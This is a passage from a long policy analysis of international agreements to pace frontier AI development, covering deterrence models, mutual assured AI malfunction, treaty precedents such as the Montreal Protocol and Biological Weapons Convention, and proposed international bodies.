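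δᵏ × (19.5 − 32.5w) ≥ 4.5.

If w is 30% and discovery takes one period, the lowest weight doubles from 0.23 to 0.46. If w is above about 46%, no weight is high enough. Patience then makes cheating more attractive, because a patient company cares more about a lasting prize.

Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem because a victim can strike back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a first strike succeeds with probability π, brings a gain of V if it works and retaliation costing D if it doesn't, and costs I to launch. It pays only if

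V > [I + (1 − π) × D] ÷ π.

With a 1% chance of success, the gain would have to be more than 99 times the loss from retaliation. According to the paper, a state with the first AGI would face no such retaliation, because it would dominate its rivals completely.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He thinks AGI is unlikely to protect a country's cities from nuclear weapons, which an enemy could deliver by missile or smuggle in beforehand. If he is right, w is small between the United States and China, and the ordinary threat of ending an agreement can work. Companies have no equivalent deterrent against each other, but courts and regulators can still punish a company that has won the market.

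The time available to respond may also shrink while an agreement is in force. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause observed by a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower broke the pause at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. If computing power doubles every six months, a follower that breaks the pause after two years would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

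A shorter response time requires closer monitoring. In Gan's example, if catching up takes less than 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than cooperation is worth.

| Conditions | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
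| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |

The inputs are assumptions, so the exact number of months means little, but the example shows why a long pause needs more than a ban on training. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause by the United States and China, about three times as long as the basic example allows. A limit on new chips or cheaper inspections would slow the loss of response time.

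### Inducements and penalties

Parties can make compliance more rewarding or cheating more costly.

| Tool | What a cheat stands to lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared benefits, such as cheap AI services | A continuing service or income | Someone must pay even when everyone complies |
| Access to chips and models | Computing power and tools that it can't easily replace | Chips already delivered, and weights already copied, help it to race |
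| Joint safety research | New results and outside help | It keeps what it has already learned |
| Trade measures | Markets and supplies | They also hurt the countries that impose them |
| Loss of government contracts | Revenue | A company that expects to win the race may not care |
| Liability | Compensation for the harm it causes | Payment comes after the harm, and only up to what the company owns |
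| Suspension of the deal | The other side's restraint | Everyone races again |

Penalties cost little if everyone complies, but they rarely persuade an outsider to join. Inducements can, although they have to last as long as the agreement does. They work best when the provider supplies them continuously and can stop. For example, a country that rents computing power to a partner by the month can end the rental, but one that has already shipped 100,000 chips has little leverage left.

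Neither tool compensates for slow detection. Suppose compliance brings an extra benefit of 5 per period, which a cheater also receives until the others find out. If that takes 12 periods, the benefit lowers the weight needed for restraint only slightly, from 0.885 to 0.87. Cutting the delay to four periods would lower it to 0.69. A government should usually pay for faster inspections rather than a larger reward.

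In the same Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage recommends a range of penalties for noncompliance, each with a specified trigger, including withholding new chips, remotely switching off chips already sold, tariffs, embargoes and, in extreme cases, military force. Compliant countries would get early access to commercial AI and some technical knowledge. Graded penalties make threats more believable, since few governments would start a trade war over a late report. Remote switches would make it possible to penalize countries that already have the chips they need, but China would be reluctant to depend on hardware that Washington could turn off.

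Joint safety research can tempt companies to go faster by giving them safer methods, as in the assurance game at R = 40. It supports restraint best if the partners continue it only while they keep to a limit on speed.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think rival states will restrain each other by threatening sabotage, even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

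In the claimed mechanism, states fear that the only country with a superintelligence might dominate all the others, and that a country that lost control of one might destroy them. Rivals would therefore disable a threatening project before it was finished. They could begin with covert sabotage of training runs and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and attacks on other targets. No state would try to race ahead, because each would expect this response.

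Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three premises, taking the United States as the leader:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70% likely).
2. In that case, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

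Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the whole mechanism works. The percentages are personal judgements, but they show that an argument with three plausible steps can still be more likely to fail than to work.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the standoff would be more stable if states discussed which projects they would attack, agreed on how their responses would escalate, allowed inspections and avoided hardening their data centres against sabotage.

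Critics have focused on what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

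Recent experience favours the critics here. Anthropic estimates that Claude came to lead about a quarter of the company's research within six months. There was no single day in that period when a rival would have had clear grounds for an attack. If the share approaches 100%, a foreign intelligence service may struggle to tell 90% from full autonomy.

Sabotage may also achieve too little. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers can restore a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A delay may not deter a government that expects either to dominate the world or to lose everything. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear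 weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that big data centres are hard to hide or bury, chip supplies are fragile, and protecting a project would itself slow it down. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because failed threats would still show how seriously its rivals took the danger. The value of a delay depends on the size of the lead. Sabotage that delayed American companies by six months would use up most of a seven-month lead, but it would gain little time for safety if China continued at full speed.

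Another objection is that states may be too afraid to attack. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy document that allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals will have reasons to attack whether or not anyone adopts their proposals, so it is safer to set expectations in advance. Iranian drones have since struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls these March 2026 strikes the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres. The strikes show that data centres are no longer off limits in a war, but they don't show that a state would start a war to stop a training run.

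MIRI also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections but need inspections to know when sabotage is justified. The threat could also become more dangerous over time. If cyber defences improve until covert sabotage no longer works, as *Against racing to AGI* warns, states will have only missiles left to threaten with.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, recommend nearly the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each to disperse and protect its own. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no country ever faces a single moment when it must attack or submit. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience, drawing on the developments that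 stabilised the Cold War.

Small, dispersed and hidden data centres are harder to bomb, but they are also harder to inspect. Parties to an agreement could keep large training runs in declared, concentrated sites and promise not to attack those sites while inspectors had access. Military force would then be a response to a proven violation of a known rule, which Brundage distinguishes from a pre-emptive strike based on suspicion.

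### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how trade rules can draw states into an agreement. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The original treaty required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required a complete phase-out.

The Montreal Protocol removed most of the advantage a country could have gained by staying out and selling CFCs to everyone else. Under *Article 4* (UNEP), members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from 1 January 1990. Later, they also had to stop exporting these CFCs to non-members and stop importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it followed the treaty's rules anyway.

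Each new member shrank the market left to non-members, which made staying outside more expensive. The trade bans also protected members from being undercut, so members had a reason to enforce them.

Trade bans alone would have made poor countries pay for a problem that rich ones had mostly caused. The Montreal Protocol therefore gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties also created a fund to pay the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined, which both did. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

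Members of the Montreal Protocol that fell behind usually got help before punishment. When Russia and several of its neighbours missed their deadlines in the 1990s, a committee of ten states worked out schedules with them, and international funding helped them comply. The treaty also survived serious cheating. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose after 2012. Scientists reported the rise in 2018 and later traced much of it to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

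Only a few firms make AI chips, as was the case with CFCs, so members of an agreement could refuse to supply countries that stay outside. But an AI agreement would be harder to sustain than the one on CFCs, for three reasons. Nobody has a safe substitute for a more capable model, whereas substitutes for CFCs soon became available and DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell them. Cheating would also be more tempting, because advanced AI might let a country dominate the world, while the gains from making banned CFCs were small. Finally, inducements would be expensive. With H100 chips at $30,000 each, $240 million buys only 8,000, so a fund for poorer states would probably have to offer shared access to models and computing power.

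### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. From the mid-1970s the programme worked partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to do civilian research. It employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected a leak but could not prove it.

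Much of the proof came from what people disclosed. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Even then, the response was mainly private diplomacy. Russia agreed to visits by American and British experts, but the visits soon stopped, and outsiders never saw the main military laboratories.

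The violation thus stayed at least partly hidden for about 17 years, and the Soviet Union faced little punishment afterwards. Fear may also have contributed to the violation. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed that the United States was cheating too, until he visited American sites in 1991 and found them abandoned or converted. Inspections could have exposed the Soviet violation and also reassured the Soviet Union about American compliance.

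Brundage judges that norms against biological weapons have at least slowed their spread to smaller states and terrorists. But attempts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol that it thought would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

Some limits on AI would have the same weakness. Equipment used to make vaccines can also make biological weapons, and an AI agent that writes ordinary software can also improve its successor. A promise not to use AI for certain research would be hard to verify, like the Biological Weapons Convention, unless evaluators could read the companies' records. A limit on large training runs would be closer to the Montreal Protocol, because inspectors can at least count the chips.

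### Exit, review and breach clauses

Countries are more willing to join an agreement that they can leave. But if leaving is too easy, a country can enjoy the benefits of membership while it prepares to leave and do what the agreement forbids. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the withdrawal and needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

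An AI agreement should therefore require the full notice period every time a state withdraws, and keep limits and inspections in force throughout. Three months may be too short, because ten thousand chips can complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days and the other parties would need time to restart their own projects. A departing state should also lose access to rented computing power and return or disable any chips it received under the deal, so that the agreement does not supply the means for a breakout.

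Review clauses keep the rules up to date. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for a chemical already covered, and the change binds every member without a new ratification. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention review the treaty about every five years, but they decide by consensus, so one state can block any decision. An AI agreement needs faster reviews than either. If Gan's basic example were accurate, a review after two years would come about five months too late.

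A breach clause must state who decides whether a violation has happened, how quickly the accused must explain it, and what happens next. Ending the agreement at the first accusation would be a mistake, because a false alarm could end it even if every party complied. If inspectors raised a false alarm in 2% of periods, the agreement would last 50 periods on average.

A temporary suspension can deter cheating if it is long enough. In the example at R = 0, a cheat gains 4.5 for every hidden period and loses 15 for every period in which the others race in response. A patient company that has cheated for 12 periods has gained 54, so the suspension must last at least four periods to outweigh the gain. Impatient companies would require a longer suspension. In general, the length of a suspension should depend on how long the violation lasted as well as how serious it looked.

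The response to a violation also has to avoid causing the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent. The other parties can start by imposing trade penalties and cutting off the violator's access to shared computing power, because neither step requires them to race. If the violation continued, they could relax their own limits by a fixed amount.

### States and companies that never join

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. An AI agreement can work without countries and companies that lack the chips or skills to build systems close to the frontier, but it can't work for long if a major developer stays out, because members can slow down only until that developer catches up.

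Parties can start by making their duties conditional on who else joins. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together represented at least two thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of the substances it controlled. An AI treaty could take effect only once its members held a similar share of the world's advanced chips. If one country owned most of them, the treaty should also name the rivals that must join. In an assurance game, where each party prefers to cooperate if the others do, a condition like this removes the fear of being the only one to hold back.

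Members can then penalize countries that stay outside. They could refuse to sell chips, lease computing power or share advanced models with a country that doesn't accept inspections. This would work on most states, but much less well on China if it could supply itself. Following the example of the Montreal Protocol, members could exempt a country that allows inspections without formally joining. This might help governments that want an agreement's benefits but object to international institutions.

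Companies need different treatment. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the Accord, and a start-up could hire a signatory's researchers and ignore the signatory's promises. Signatories that jointly refused to deal with such companies would risk an antitrust suit for organising a boycott. Governments have safer methods, such as binding every developer by law, as the European Union does, writing the same duties into public contracts, or making chip suppliers and cloud companies check that large customers comply.

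Some outsiders will still release dangerous models or move to a country that doesn't regulate them. Brundage therefore thinks governments should also monitor the misuse of AI and prepare society to withstand it, since stronger cyber defences and protection against pandemics help even against developers who have made no commitments. Members may also want a clause that lets them speed up if an outsider gets close to the frontier. It should require evidence from an independent body and permit only as much acceleration as the members need to stay ahead. Without those conditions, any company that wanted to race could use an outsider as an excuse.

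## Using international bodies

An agreement may need a third party to rule on a suspected violation, judge how close an outsider is to the frontier, or run a shared fund. International bodies could do this work. They now gather evidence and write general standards, but have almost no power over frontier companies.

| Function | Main bodies today | Membership | Power over a frontier company |
|---|---|---|---|
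| Establishing facts | International AI Safety Report, UN scientific panel | Over 100 experts for the report, 40 for the panel | None |
| Setting standards | ISO, G7 and OECD, Council of Europe | From seven rich countries (G7) to most of the world (ISO) | Only through national law or contracts |
| Testing models | Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Whatever access the company grants |
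| Certifying | Private auditors who apply ISO standards | Any company can apply | They can withdraw a certificate |
| Distributing benefits | UN agencies, China's new AI organisation | Nearly every state in the UN, 38 in the Chinese body | None |
| Enforcing rules | UN Security Council, in principle | 15 states, five with vetoes | Only through states |

### Establishing facts

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments commissioned a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) explains that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, while the experts who wrote the report had full control of the text. The report has come out yearly since January 2025. By contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes five to seven years to complete a full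 assessment, and governments approve its summaries line by line. That procedure is slow, but it makes it harder for those governments to dispute the findings later.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to its own AI panel for three years. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to the UN. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate", Newsday reports, though America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for it, as did China and Russia.

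The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July, and a comprehensive one is due in 2027. Its main warning, as summarised by the UN (2026), is that governments that wait for conclusive evidence about AI may miss their chance to prevent harm. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the report's findings that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, and that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

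Bengio also chairs the older report, and the two cover many of the same topics. Neither group can make a company hand over data, so both depend mainly on what companies and researchers publish. An agreement could give them a more specific task, such as estimating how quickly better algorithms make a compute cap less effective. A panel could publish this estimate every six months so that the parties could adjust the cap, but it would need confidential data from the companies to make the estimate accurate.

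### Setting standards

Summits have produced most of the political promises on AI safety. Over four meetings, the number of participants grew, but catastrophic risk received less attention.

| Summit | Who signed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | A declaration on the dangers of frontier models, and the scientific report |
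| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first; separately, ten countries and the EU | Company safety frameworks, and a plan to link AI safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | A declaration on access to AI, with voluntary cooperation on security |

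The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has a more regular procedure. In 2023 it adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow it. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Answering is voluntary, and the OECD does not verify the answers. Tanner and colleagues report that the G7 updated the questionnaire in May 2026, adding new sources of data, but that the texts its leaders issued at their Évian summit a month later did not mention the process. At the summit, the leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies and agreed mostly on protecting children.

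The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024 (JURIST, *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature*, 2024), and countries outside Europe can join. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Parties must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the treaty excludes national defence, lets each state choose how to deal with private companies and sets no limit on training. It shows that a binding AI treaty is possible when its duties are general enough for governments to meet largely with existing laws.

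Technical standards are more precise but take longer to produce. ISO usually takes about three years to develop one, several times as long as the American lead over China in AI.

### Testing and certifying

In San Francisco in November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member.

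The network has run three joint tests. In the first, institutes put the same questions to Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second, they tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards tended to work slightly worse outside English, and human reviewers had to check the AI programs that graded the answers. The third examined AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information.

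These exercises improve methods, but they don't determine whether a company may release a model. The first two used models whose weights were already public. For unreleased models, each institute relies on its own agreements with companies. Tanner and colleagues note that the American institute, CAISI, reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, in addition to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

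Common methods would let institutes accept each other's results. If frontier companies released 20 models a year and ten institutes each tested every model, the institutes would run 200 evaluations. By sharing results, they could run 20, or 40 if they tested each model twice. But a country that accepts a foreign test has to trust that the foreign government was not lenient with its own company.

Certification is less developed. Private auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI published in December 2023. A certificate confirms that a company has procedures for identifying and handling risks, but not that any of its models are safe. No international body yet certifies how well a state regulates AI.

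### Distributing benefits

Most governments have no frontier company to regulate and want to know how they will get access to AI. The question of access dominated the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers attended. The organisers received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues.

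The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and no commitments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which views were converging:

- AI is promising for development if countries build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, especially children's, at every stage.
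- No government or company can govern AI alone.

Even this may overstate the agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) points out that the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, never mentioned human rights in its joint statement, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay stressed them. It found that access to technology was the only theme that could lead to real commitments, and that states said very little in their statements about where to deal with threats to peace and security. The Dialogue's next session is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Tanner and colleagues say it has no mandate to meet after that.

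China has moved faster with an organisation of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO is outside the UN system, Caixin Global (2026) notes, though the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that there were 38 founding members by then and that China was the first to ratify.

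A council will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists its priorities as providing training and access for developing countries, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds harmonising technical standards. This could matter more in the long run, because countries that build on Chinese standards will find it easier to buy Chinese systems. None of these priorities involves limiting or inspecting frontier development.

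Experts at the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China had helped other countries more by publishing open models. They also said few African states had joined, but SESEC lists 13, including Kenya, Ethiopia and South Africa.

The United States has a rival group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by late June 2026. Participants at Brookings worried that the two groups would split AI governance into American and Chinese camps. Some countries have ties to both camps. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes. These countries could act as go-betweens, but they would have a lot to lose if either side made them choose.

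### Enforcing rules

The UN Security Council is the only international body that can impose sanctions binding on every state. The United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could act against a third country that alarmed them both but not against either of them. The Council of Europe's treaty relies on meetings of its parties for enforcement, and the OECD relies on publicity. Outside the EU, enforcement therefore depends on what states are willing to do to each other through trade, sanctions or force.

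Pax Silica brings together governments with authority over the most important steps in making AI chips. The Netherlands has joined, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles. Its declaration is nonbinding and does not mention limiting AI. But if its members decided to sell chips only to countries that accepted inspections, they could enforce that condition more effectively than any UN body could.

### The Manchester Compact

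Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, sets out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
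2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help governments that can't afford an institute of their own.

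The four guardrails are still too imprecise for anyone to say whether a country has broken one. Incident reporting and independent checks would be the easiest to make precise, since laws and contracts already contain versions of both. Keeping control is the hardest, because nobody has a reliable test for it. None of the four limits the speed of development, so pacing would require other agreements even if every country complied fully.

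The G20 has the right members for coordinating on advanced AI. It includes the United States, India, Brazil, the EU and the African Union, as well as China, which is not in the G7, and it is smaller than the UN. But it works by consensus, has no permanent staff and cannot bind its members. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. The US government rejects global governance of AI, so Britain will probably do better with matching national rules than with anything that looks like a world regulator.

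The Financial Stability Board is a good precedent for turning a G20 declaration into lasting work. G20 leaders created it at their London summit in April 2009, during the financial crisis. The board has no legal power over banks, but its members review each other's rules, and it coordinates standards that national regulators enforce. A compact that gave the network of safety institutes a similar job and invited China to join would achieve more than another declaration of principles.

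### An agency modelled on the IAEA

Lewis Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divide proposals for new bodies into four types:

| Proposed body | Job | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | Weak evidence, and political pressure on the experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states adopt them and perhaps check compliance | Keeping up with the technology, and getting important states to join |
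| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop advanced AI and share access to it | Spreading capabilities that people can misuse |
| AI Safety Project | Give researchers the computing power and models for safety work | Getting access to companies' models without drawing their best safety staff away |

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report already cover much of the commission's role. The usual model for the second type is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. The agency helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they don't divert material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and gain a right to peaceful technology. If a state breaks the rules, the agency's 35-member board can report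 it to the Security Council. The agency's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year.

The basic bargain also suits advanced AI. A country without a frontier company could accept inspection of its data centres in return for reliable access to advanced models. A permanent technical staff would also be useful, because inspectors need years of experience and governments change.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's division of duties is a poor model for AI. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and does not limit their arsenals. In those five states, the IAEA inspects only the civilian facilities they volunteer. An AI agency built the same way would inspect every country except the United States and China, which together own nine tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. To make the transition to advanced AI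 safer, the agency would have to start with those two countries. A closer precedent for inspecting them is arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each side sent inspectors to the other.

Reporting a violation also does not stop it by itself. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993 and again in 2003, but the Council imposed its first broad sanctions only in October 2006, after the country had tested a nuclear weapon. An AI agency would need penalties that members had agreed on in advance and could apply without a vote that the accused could veto.

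### A joint laboratory modelled on CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because none of them could afford a large accelerator alone. People from countries that had recently been at war worked there together. CERN now has 25 member states, which pay roughly in proportion to their national income. Its convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. CERN built the Large Hadron Collider and found the Higgs boson.

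Proposals for a "CERN for AI" range from a laboratory that does only safety research to one that would be the only place in the world allowed to build the most advanced models, so they need to be judged separately.

A safety laboratory resembles CERN in the important respects, because its results would be useful to everyone and it could publish most of them. It would also be affordable. CERN's annual budget is about 1.2 billion Swiss francs (roughly $1.5 billion), which would buy 50,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months, though this leaves nothing for buildings, electricity or staff. A laboratory of that size could study models fairly close to the frontier without leading it. It would still need companies to lend it their best models, and they would worry about theft. Like other joint safety research,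 its work would help most alongside a limit on the speed of AI development.

A single laboratory for frontier development is a much bigger step. It would end the race among its members, because they would all own the result. It would differ from CERN, which never had to shut down private competitors and whose discovery of the Higgs boson gave nobody power over others. A joint AI project would have to keep its model weights secret, which conflicts with CERN's rule of publication, and its members would have to agree on who could use the model and how. Whoever controlled the laboratory would hold extraordinary power. Time is another obstacle, since CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first ran it in 2008. An AI project could start sooner by taking over existing data centres, if companies or governments were willing to give them up.

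### Certifying states and restricting trade

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. It would work as follows:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for national regulation, such as a licence for large training runs.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and regulates its own companies.
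3. The organisation's auditors check whether the laws are adequate and whether the state enforces them.
4. Members refuse to import goods that use AI from uncertified states, and refuse to export specialised inputs such as AI chips to them.

Some proposals for international AI oversight draw on aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states oversee air safety, but individual countries impose the penalties. In May 2021 American officials found that Mexico's aviation regulator fell short of ICAO's standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any until Mexico regained its safety rating in September 2023.

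In finance, the Financial Action Task Force publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that a listing cuts the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The Task Force cannot fine anyone, but banks and investors react to the list on their own.

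This design has advantages for AI. Companies would show their secrets only to their own government. The organisation could stay small because it would closely audit perhaps a few dozen national regulators instead of every developer. Countries could adopt different laws as long as they met the minimum.

The import ban is the weakest part of the proposal, because a car or medicine designed with AI looks like any other. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced the same problem with products made using CFCs but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that restricting such products was not feasible. Software is even harder to restrict, because anyone can download an open-weight model. A ban on exporting chips to uncertified states would be much easier to apply and would probably account for most of the scheme's effect. Members would also have to defend their restrictions under world trade rules,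 which allow exceptions for health and security but not as a cover for protectionism.

The approach also depends on national governments being honest, and it leaves out military AI. A government that runs a secret project could still pass an audit of how it regulates companies. The organisation would also struggle to withhold a certificate from a great power. The Financial Action Task Force found in 2016 that the United States failed its standard on revealing who really owns companies, but it has never put the country on its grey list. Certification therefore could not make the United States and China accept an agreement, though it could spread one to most of the world once they had.

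### A small club or every state

A small group of governments can decide faster than a large one. Suppose a decision needs consensus and each government has an independent 2% chance of blocking it. Two governments would agree 96% of the time, 20 would agree 67% of the time, and all 193 members of the UN would agree only 2% of the time. Real governments influence each other, so these figures only illustrate the difficulty. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes a meeting where participants kept returning to the gap between the speed of AI and the speed of multilateral negotiation.

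Voting avoids deadlock but can lose the support of the members who matter most. The UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel over the objections of the United States, which has three quarters of the relevant computing power. The panel can do its work anyway because it only writes reports, but a limit on training would be worthless if the United States had voted against it.

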